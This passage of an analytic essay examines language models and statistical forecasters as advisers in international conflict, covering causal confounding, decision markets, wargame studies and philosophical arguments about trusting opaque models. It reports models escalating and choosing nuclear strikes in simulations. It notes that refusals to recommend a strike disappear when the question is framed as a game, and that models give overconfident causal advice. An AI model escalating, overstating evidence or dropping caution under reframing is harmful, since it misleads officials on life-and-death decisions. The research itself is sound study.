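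The reasoning can still contain useful information. When Yuan and colleagues removed it from their correction method, the improvement in the Brier score fell from 9% to under 3%. An analyst can also use the text as a list of evidence to check, even if it doesn't explain the forecast. But a forecast averaged over five runs comes with five sets of reasons and may match none of their conclusions.

Users could test a model's explanation of its forecast by removing the evidence it cites and running the system again. If the explanation cites troop movements but the forecast stays the same without reports of them, the explanation is probably wrong. Users would need many runs with and without the reports, because the forecasts also vary by chance. An explanation that passed the test would make the model less opaque, but it wouldn't show that withdrawing the troops would prevent the war.

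### Better decisions or more confidence

Advice from a language model can make people better forecasters. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. One group's model followed the methods of superforecasters, while another's was designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group whose weaker model gave no numerical forecasts. The superforecasting model had a clearer advantage over the overconfident one only after the researchers excluded one unusual question. The experiment didn't test the effect of explanations separately, but people who could reliably tell good reasoning from bad should have gained much less from the overconfident model.

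In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of explanations on people who used an AI system's advice to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Their decisions were no better than when they saw only the advice and the system's confidence.

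Those tasks are very different from diplomacy, and officials may read more critically than participants in an online study. Foreign ministries could test this with the experiment described earlier, in which officials see accurate and inaccurate forecasts, a random half of them with explanations. Language models make the experiment easy to run because they can write equally fluent explanations for accurate forecasts and for ones that researchers know are wrong.

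## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

An official who consults a language model in a crisis needs to know what would happen under each option, such as sending an ultimatum, opening talks or waiting. A model with an excellent forecasting record can get this wrong, because its record comes from cases in which leaders had their own reasons for acting as they did. Some researchers have tested whether models can predict the effects of actions. Others have put models in charge of simulated countries. These simulations show which options the models favour, but not whether those options would work.

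### Why a good forecaster can give bad advice

In the earlier example, peacekeepers helped but looked harmful because they were sent to the worst crises. The same problem can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose that in 100 past crises, half the opponents were bluffing and half were determined. An ultimatum makes a bluffer more likely to back down but provokes a determined opponent. Leaders had good intelligence, so they sent most of their ultimatums to bluffers.

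| Opponent | Ultimatums | Risk of war | Wars | No ultimatum | Risk of war | Wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffing | 40 | 5% | 2 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Determined | 10 | 60% | 6 | 40 | 30% | 12 |
| All | 50 | 16% | 8 | 50 | 26% | 13 |

A model that learned from this record would forecast a 16% risk of war after an ultimatum and a 26% risk without one. Both forecasts would be well calibrated as long as leaders kept choosing the same way. But a leader who can't tell whether the opponent is bluffing faces a 32.5% risk with an ultimatum and a 20% risk without one. If that leader asks the model which option is safer and issues an ultimatum as a result, the risk of war rises by more than half.

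The model could correct the error if it had the information the earlier leaders had, but the histories and news reports that language models are trained on seldom include secret intelligence.

### Conditional forecasts and decision markets

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if some condition holds. For example, climate scientists project temperatures for different levels of pollution. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) recommends giving a conditional forecast for each option when issuing a single forecast would make it wrong, a problem described earlier. Each forecast still has to be right about cause and effect. This also applies to the 16% and 26% in the example, which are conditional forecasts too.

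Betting markets have this problem too. In a conditional prediction market, traders might bet on whether war will break out if the government sends an ultimatum, and get their money back if it doesn't send one. Traders who expected the leader to act on good intelligence would treat an ultimatum as a sign that the opponent was bluffing, and would bet on a low risk of war. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that these markets have the same problems as observational studies. Futarchy is a proposal to let such markets choose government policy. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* also distinguishes observing an action from taking it, and *Prediction Markets are Confounded* constructs a case, set around the 2016 US election, in which futarchy leads a society to the wrong decision.

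Forecasters can also have a reason to mislead. Suppose an adviser is confident about what talks would achieve but unsure about an ultimatum. If the adviser predicts that an ultimatum would be a disaster, the leader will choose talks, and nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast may therefore fail to reward honesty. Choosing partly at random can solve this. A government could follow the best forecast 99% of the time, take the other option 1% of the time, and make the rewards for forecasts about the rarer choice about 100 times as large. Forecasters would then have equal reason to be honest about both options.

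Choosing actions at random would also remove the confounding, because an ultimatum sent at random is not a sign that the opponent is bluffing. But no responsible government would decide at random whether to threaten war, so advisers in a real crisis have to rely on other evidence about the effects of actions.

### Testing models on the effects of actions

Randomised experiments offer a good test because they measure what an action changes. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models read the plans that economists publish before running a study and predicted the size of the effects with small errors across a range of interventions. The results came out after the models' cut-off dates. With older findings, a model may repeat what was in its training data, which is a problem for benchmarks such as *InterveneBench* (2026), which draws on 744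 existing studies of policy interventions.

Models did much worse at simulating the participants in two field experiments that promoted COVID-19 vaccination, in rural Ghana and in Sweden. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports that some models misjudged vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and that their estimates of the campaigns' effects varied erratically in size and even direction. Models trained on quantitative data could reproduce the vaccination rates without learning how the campaigns changed them.

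*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that models whose simulated answers looked equally realistic could differ greatly in how accurately they estimated treatment effects. Choosing prompts that made the answers more realistic could make these estimates less accurate. A foreign ministry that compared models only on how well they matched past events could therefore choose the worse adviser.

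Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to diplomacy. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, they put simulated participants through foreign-policy experiments that other researchers had run with people, both individually and in groups. The models got the direction of the effects right in three experiments but could misjudge their size. Zhu and colleagues suggest using such simulations to choose which ideas to test on people. An official would also need to know the size of an effect, because it helps determine how high a risk must be to justify acting.

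The good results in economics may not extend to crises. Economists have run many similar trials that a model can learn from, but nobody has run a trial of ultimatums. *EconCausal* (2025) found that models handled causal findings well when the context was explicit, but also applied those findings where they no longer held. A model that learned that sanctions worked against one country might recommend them against another where they would fail.

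A cautious adviser would admit when the evidence shows only a correlation. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which examines models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, the context of a request can suppress or restore this caution. Officials who ask a model for a recommendation may therefore get a more confident causal claim than if they had asked it to assess the evidence.

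### The simulations of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a language model play all eight countries in a simulated world for 14 days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and averaged each day's total across countries.

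All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 escalated the most of the four models with safety training. In the scenario that began without a conflict, its average escalation score rose from 10 to 26, and 0.2% of its actions were nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, once explained a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it," and such attacks made up about 7% of its actions.

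*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams. The teams played a game in which they advised the US president during a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating teams of six, with 80 games for each set-up. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The equivalent figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

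A model's agreement with experts on most actions can hide a dangerous difference on one. GPT-3.5 matched the experts most often, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis.

The simulated players also did not behave like different people. Teams of pacifists made much the same choices as teams of "aggressive sociopaths", and Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the discussions.

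### Which countries models advise to use force

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, worked with the company Scale AI to test models on single questions instead of long games. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), their first benchmark, used 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers substituted different countries into these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models.

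The models differed most on escalation. Qwen2 72B and the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, recommended force far more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recommendations also varied by country. When the only choice was whether to use force, three of the models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia.

The same group followed this with a benchmark on nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

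In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and a sensible adviser might take those doctrines into account.

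The differences between answers to the same question are harder to defend. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, but the models only slightly favored particular positions in the list. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite advice.

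### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Twelve of the games had a deadline. The table leaves out the three self-play games.

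| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, even while it was losing, and its opponents learned to exploit this. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A safety test that used only open-ended games could have missed how GPT-5.2 behaved under a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have contributed to the change.

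The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games. A player reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. No model used any of the game's eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear actions.

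### From simulated choices to real advice

These results depend heavily on how researchers word the situation. In an earlier study by Payne, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose to escalate only once in more than 700 decisions about diplomatic crises. Language can also matter. Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

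*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) had nine models play a country competing for an invented resource called "oranium". Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the question was framed as a move in an academic game. Researchers may therefore be measuring behaviour that officials would not see if they asked directly. But military planners often describe their work as an exercise, which could bring out the same behaviour.

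The rules of a game can also reward aggression. Every contest in Payne's tournament had a winner, and most ended in a knockout, so a model that made concessions might have lost. Real governments can compromise in ways that leave both sides better off. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some arms-control questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

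Payne suggests that models may use nuclear weapons so readily because they lack the fear that held leaders back in 1962. The absence of real stakes in a simulation can't by itself explain why the models in Lamparth's game chose differently from the human experts, who didn't face a real war either.

Even a realistic choice would not show that the advice was good. In Rivera's simulation, the researchers decided in advance how each action would change a country's military strength and other characteristics, and GPT-3.5 generated the account of what followed. If a threat succeeded, that depended on those rules and GPT-3.5's output, so it was not evidence of how a foreign government would respond. The two benchmarks cannot show whether advice is good either, because they have no correct answers.

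Inconsistency is the finding most likely to apply to real advice, because detecting it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Officials can check for it by asking the same question several times, reordering the options and changing the names of the countries. If the advice changes for no good reason, they shouldn't rely on any one answer.

### The case for using them

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict these systems are premature because users can reduce escalation themselves. They repeated Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each version ten times. Making the model's output less random cut its average escalation score by up to 48%. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

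This is good evidence that a few words of instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour, though it comes from a single small model. It doesn't show that the advice improved, because the score measured only escalation, not whether countries achieved their aims. A model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. The result is also worrying, because an official who wanted support for an attack could presumably change the instructions to encourage escalation.

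Language models can read more documents than a human staff can, and faster. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer who gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Planners could also use models to play many more wargames than they could with people. They can find possibilities in these games that they had overlooked, even if the games can't establish how likely those possibilities are.

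There is some evidence that models can add options. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "None of the above", the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. They rarely proposed something entirely new, but they often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for instance by recommending diplomacy with a fallback in reserve. A well-chosen condition can be more useful than a new idea in a real negotiation.

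A model might also help officials counter groupthink, the tendency of a close group to suppress its doubts. Asking one model to simulate a debate seems a poor way to do this, since the discussions in Lamparth's study were harmonious. Officials could instead ask several models separately, since the eight in the nuclear benchmark differed considerably on escalation. They could also ask for the strongest case against the plan they prefer. They would still have to check the arguments, but a good objection is useful even if the model can't estimate how likely the objection is to prove right.

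### Official use and rules

Rivera and colleagues cite a 2023 Bloomberg report that the Pentagon was testing five language models on military planning in a simulated conflict. Since then, the State Department has set up a hub to encourage its staff to experiment with AI in diplomatic work, and the Air Force has let its personnel try language models through NIPRGPT. A model that summarises cables well may still give poor advice about a blockade. Jensen and colleagues (2025) advise institutions to test a model for each use before relying on it.

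Other disclosures concern intelligence and warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify potential targets in the 2026 war against Iran, which greatly shortened the process. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radar and other sources to identify missile threats. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reduce false missile tracks. Such software classifies what sensors detect and doesn't recommend a policy, but it could strongly influence which policy seems necessary.

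According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision about using nuclear weapons to people. They are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have required human oversight of nuclear launch decisions.

These commitments apply to the final decision and allow AI in the work that leads up to it. Suppose a model summarises the radar data, estimates the enemy's intentions and drafts three possible responses. A president who chooses one of the three controls the decision, but cannot know what the summary left out or whether there was a better option. A rule on advice could require staff to prepare their own assessment before they see the model's, and to give the president both.

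### Advice under time pressure

Rivera and colleagues warn that officials handling large amounts of information could come to follow a model's recommendations with very little thought, leaving the model effectively in charge. Agahi also warns against relying too much on automated assessments, because a system that correctly detects a launch may still lack the political context needed to judge whether it is an attack.

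An invented example illustrates why time matters. Suppose a model gives seriously wrong advice in 5% of crises, and officials catch four out of five of these errors when they have an hour to question the advice, but only one out of five when they have ten minutes. They would act on the wrong advice in 1% of crises if they had an hour and 4% if they had ten minutes.

Faster analysis could make decisions safer or more dangerous. If a government has an hour to decide and a model cuts the analysis from 50 minutes to five, officials have 55 minutes instead of ten to discuss it and find the model's mistakes. But if they decide within 15 minutes, they still have only ten, and they may also pressure the other side to decide just as quickly.

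## Whether a good track record is enough to justify trust

Officials who have ten minutes to question a model's advice can't work through its reasoning, so they must rely on its record. Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify trust in a system that nobody can explain. Most argue from medicine, science or criminal justice. Their arguments apply only partly to conflict, because a record of accurate forecasts and a record of successful treatments are evidence for different things.

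### The case from medicine

In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Alex John London defended the use of accurate medical systems that nobody can explain. He pointed out that doctors often don't know how their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood.

London adds that medical theories are often wrong. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed the disease more often than those who didn't.

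The last premise is that a less accurate method harms patients, because it misses diseases and leads to unnecessary tests. London concludes that where causal knowledge is poor, doctors shouldn't give up accuracy for an explanation, and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

Conflict research fits the first two premises well. Nobody has a reliable theory of why wars start when they do, and some of the best-known theories forecast them badly. But the comparison with aspirin fails because the two records measure different things. Aspirin's record shows the result of an action, since people took it and their pain eased. Drug trials strengthen such a record by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who didn't. A forecasting record compares predictions with events, and it could be perfect without including any attempt to prevent a war.

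A conflict model is therefore more like a scan for tumours than a drug. London accepts this distinction. London argues that the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk correctly predicted who would die under standard care, but that how to improve their care is "a distinct, causal question". London wants regulators to approve each system only for tasks on which someone has tested it, much as they approve drugs for particular conditions. Regulators could then approve a model for ranking districts by expected deaths, but not for choosing between mediation and sanctions.

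London also wants trials that test whether patients do better when doctors use a system. The published evaluations of VIEWS and ConflictForecast score only the forecasts, not the decisions officials based on them.

Of the earlier cases, the cash that WFP sent before the flood in Bangladesh is the most like aspirin, because there is fairly good evidence that it helped, although the researchers couldn't establish why. London's argument supports sending the cash and using an accurate forecast to time it, but it doesn't support using an untested remedy, however accurate the forecast.

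### Reliable processes and justified beliefs

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take up a more general problem. Nobody can check every step of a large computer simulation, so nobody is justified in believing its results if justification requires being able to check every step.

Durán and Formanek reject the requirement to check every step. They build on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good espresso makes another good cup more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck. In Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, the process is a computer simulation, and they think much of the argument extends to other uses of computers.

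Defining reliability as producing mostly true beliefs works poorly for rare events. A program that always predicted peace would nearly always be right, while most of a useful system's warnings might be false. For forecasts, reliability therefore has to mean good calibration and some ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones.

Even with that change, reliabilism justifies only the kind of belief that the process has a record of getting right. A model's record may justify the belief that a district has a 20% risk of violence. If an official then concludes that rebuilding trust in local government would lower the risk, the record doesn't support that conclusion, which comes from the official's own reasoning.

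Durán and Formanek don't rely on the record alone either. They list four sources of reliability:

- tests that the program does its calculations correctly and that its results match observations
- agreement between models built in different ways
- a history of successes and failures with similar methods
- expert knowledge

They also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting these checks. For example, agreement between conflict models is weaker evidence than it looks if the models all learned from UCDP's records, because any gaps in those records would affect them all.

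*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) uses an example from 2016 to show why accuracy is not enough. Two computer scientists trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The network had an AUC of 0.95. When they assigned the labels at random, it did no better than chance, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that this still doesn't justify believing that someone is a criminal because of their face. Crime depends on laws and social conditions, and the network had no connection to what researchers know about either. Durán also doubts that it would do as well on a larger and more varied set of photographs.

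The philosopher Paul Humphreys has raised a different problem for reliabilism. An error can be too rare to affect a method's overall record and yet serious enough that people should stop relying on the method. A system that correctly classified 9,999 out of 10,000 radar signals could still start a nuclear war by misclassifying the remaining one. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* similarly argues that people can't responsibly just assume a result is correct when an error could have serious moral and legal consequences. A good record may justify a high degree of belief, but how much belief an official needs depends on what they are about to do.

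### The case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should have models they can read directly, so that they don't have to rely on unexplained systems. She reasons that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. (The reasons that language models write for their forecasts have a similar weakness.) She also argues that people find mistakes more easily in a model they can read.

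Rudin's most disputed premise is that readable models often lose no accuracy, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or income. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that three simple rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate. The rules also leave less room for data-entry mistakes because they need fewer inputs. If staff enter 1% of items wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain at least one error.

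Readability can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on forecasts of electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Reading the results helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the forecasts much more than changing the algorithm did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later review by Rudin and colleagues, finds no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and readability, although very small models nearly always lose some accuracy.

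If Rudin is right that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, London's argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model, since London objects only to giving up accuracy. The evidence on conflict mostly favours Rudin. The Political Instability Task Force found that neural networks hardly improved on simple regressions, and very simple models have matched complex ones in forecasting continuing violence. First outbreaks are a harder test of Rudin's claim. ConflictForecast detects some of them from news topics, whose meaning is less clear than that of age or income because an algorithm decides which words belong together. A government could ask its supplier to build the best readable model it can from the same data, and pay for the opaque model only if it does better on hard cases.

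### How readable DynAttn is

*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* presents a neural network that is meant to be both accurate and interpretable. It multiplies each input by a number called a gate, and training pushes the gates of unhelpful inputs towards zero, so an analyst can see which inputs have little effect on the forecast. The other inputs go into a neural network whose calculations nobody can follow by eye. The country version has about 888,000 adjustable numbers, and the researchers train it separately for each country. By Rudin's standard, the model is still opaque, although it provides some useful summaries.

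The researchers compared its forecasts with those of VIEWS for August 2024 to July 2025. The table gives the typical error in monthly deaths, with large errors weighted more heavily.

| Forecast | DynAttn | VIEWS |
|---|---|---|
| Countries, 1 month ahead | 105 | 282 |
| Countries, 12 months ahead | 278 | 505 |
| Grid cells, 1 month ahead | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| Grid cells, 7 months ahead | 50.1 | 50.1 |
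| Grid cells, 12 months ahead | 11.0 | 14.3 |

DynAttn did better in most months, but each row covers a single month, and the researchers could already see the outcomes when they published. The comparison may also favour DynAttn because it forecasts deaths from all organised violence, including fighting between criminal groups in Mexico, whereas VIEWS usually forecasts only conflicts that involve a government. The researchers don't report a comparison with a simple, readable benchmark such as Conflictology. DynAttn had no advantage in the seventh month, when it would have mattered most. Both systems made an error that month about as large as if they had missed 5,700 deaths in one cell.

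The summaries are easy to mistake for the results of policy experiments. The researchers raise one input by 10% and record how much the forecast changes, which they call elasticity. Because this changes only a number in the model, it doesn't show what would happen if conditions in the country changed. Ukraine's forecast was most sensitive to life expectancy, and those for Mexico and Rwanda to how efficiently industry uses water. The Ukraine result doesn't imply that a public health campaign would end the war. The researchers warn against confusing predictive importance with causal importance, although they use causal language themselves when they call climate stress a "first-order driver" of deaths in the Sahel.

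### What a decision maker gains from reading a model

An odd result like the one for life expectancy is still useful, because it gives an analyst something to investigate. War lowers life expectancy, so the model may have learned to recognise a consequence of fighting. If so, it might fail to warn of a war that hasn't yet killed many people.

A readable model also makes it easier for people to combine its forecasts with what they know. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A diplomat could be similarly unaware of what a forecast leaves out. Suppose a model forecasts a 5% risk of violence, and a court has just annulled an election, which the diplomat thinks doubles the odds. If the model has no information about the court's decision, the diplomat should raise the estimate to about 9.5%. If the forecast already reflects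 news of the decision, raising it would count the decision twice. With a readable model, the diplomat could check whether the decision was already included.

An analyst may also notice when one of a model's inputs no longer means what it used to. If a government fixes the price of bread, a steady price no longer shows that bread is plentiful. An analyst who knows the model relies on bread prices can distrust its forecast without waiting for it to fail.

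None of this shows what would reduce the risk. Tshilidzi Marwala's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (United Nations University, 2026) recommends combining powerful models with ones that produce readable rules, and says the readable ones explain risk in terms that decision makers can act on. But a rule such as "if food prices are high and there was violence last year, the risk is high" describes only an association, as does the EU's published regression. London warns that readable models may encourage people to treat associations as causes. Governments should therefore ask for readable models to help them check forecasts, and look for other evidence about which remedies work.

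### The objection from legitimacy

People may object to the power a system gives its users even when it is accurate and easy to understand. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object on these grounds to systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and decide how to treat them. They argue that the public accepts these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, but that seven common flaws undermine those promises and are hard to fix with technical changes. They say the systems therefore fail by their developers' own standards, and whoever uses them is exercising power based on false claims. They conclude that such a system should count as illegitimate unless its developers can show otherwise.

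They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight systems they examined, though much of it was circumstantial. Their definition excludes decisions about places, such as where to send police patrols, so forecasts about countries fall outside it. Most of the flaws carry over anyway:

| Flaw | Example involving individuals | Does it apply to countries? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out only because of a planned move | Yes, since the riskiest country may not be the one that help would change |
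| The data measure something else | Arrests stand in for crimes | Yes, since reported deaths stand in for violence |
| Conditions differ from those in the training data | Courts use a tool where violent reoffending is much rarer | Yes |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A crime may be a sudden impulse | Yes, especially for first wars |
| Accuracy differs between groups | One group suffers more false alarms | Yes, for instance between countries with much and little news coverage |
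| People can't challenge the decision | The Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Partly, since governments can protest but threatened communities usually can't |
| People change their behaviour to get a better score | Job applicants add keywords to their CVs | Yes, if armed groups or governments can influence a trigger for aid |

The claim that systems fail to deliver what their developers promise applies better to anyone who promises that acting on a forecast will save $103 for every dollar spent than to a conflict forecaster that promises little and publishes its errors.

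Wang and colleagues would demand more justification for a decision that imposes a burden than for one that offers an opportunity, and more when people have no choice about it. A donor who uses a forecast to offer mediators therefore needs less justification than one who uses it to cut investment or close a border, measures that may burden people who had no part in the violence.

They also say they have found no problem in which someone could choose the best intervention without causal knowledge, so they think decisions like taking an umbrella are rare. Choosing the best intervention probably does require causal knowledge, but an agency can do a lot of good without choosing the best one, as WFP did with cash in Bangladesh.

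A partial lottery, one of the proposed alternatives, would suit aid agencies well. An agency that could help only half of the districts above a certain level of risk could choose among them at random. This would avoid treating a 12% forecast as meaningfully different from an 11% one. It would also create a comparison group, so the agency could learn whether its help worked.

Marwala objects on grounds of accountability, arguing that officials can't challenge, audit or take responsibility for a score they can't question. This is too strong, because outsiders can audit a published record without understanding the model. Anyone can compare old VIEWS forecasts with what happened, but outsiders can't check the EU's list of priority countries this way, because the EU publishes its equations and keeps the list secret. Officials can also take responsibility for a decision by stating what risk they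 accepted, what they expected their action to achieve and why. They should give those reasons even when the model has a good record.

### When a record carries over

Reliabilism allows people to extend trust from one situation to similar ones, but a forecaster's users have to judge which situations are similar. Durán points out that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Doctors in different countries treat cancer differently, so the mismatch doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, but its American record was little help in deciding whether it was.

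Wang and colleagues describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but an outside study measured 0.63 after hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the tool.

Users can correct for some changes. Suppose a model learned from a region where 10% of districts become violent each year, and an agency uses it where only 1% do. If the warning signs mean the same in both places, a district with a forecast of 30% really has a risk of about 4%. The calculation multiplies the forecast's odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old:

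$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times \frac{0.01/0.99}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.039$$

Odds of 0.039 to 1 are a probability of about 3.8%. The model ranks the districts as well as before, so its AUC would not reveal the problem. An agency that acted on forecasts of 10% or higher would respond to many districts it should leave alone, but it could correct the forecasts if it knew the new base rate.

No such formula helps if the same sign means different things in different conflicts. A lull in fighting may mean exhaustion in one war and preparation for an offensive in another. DynAttn's results suggest that such differences are common. Recent violence nearby dominated the forecasts for eastern Congo and its neighbours, while in the Sahel, measures of drought and rainfall mattered about as much as past violence. Some of these differences may be noise, because the researchers trained the models separately on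 sparse data. Still, a good record in Congo is weak evidence that forecasts for Mali will be accurate.

Modellers can test for this directly. They can train a model without any data from West Africa and then score its forecasts there, or train it on data up to 2015 and measure how fast its accuracy declines. The second test is worth repeating because accuracy can fall over time, as it did in later years for the Task Force's model. Developers also retrain or replace their models, so the model in use today may not be the one that produced the record. If they always retrain in the same way, users can reasonably trust the procedure. A language model's record is weaker evidence about a new model from the same company, because the company may have changed almost everything about how the model works.

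Causal knowledge is useful even to someone who isn't trying to change the outcome. Engineers know why a bridge stands, so they can calculate what load would bring it down before anyone drives across. But a forecaster who knows only that a pattern has held may not learn what conditions would break it until it fails.

An action that worked in one crisis may not work in another. Cash helped families in Bangladesh, but in a besieged town with empty shops it might only raise prices. If an agency knew that the cash had worked by letting people buy food, it would send food to the town instead.
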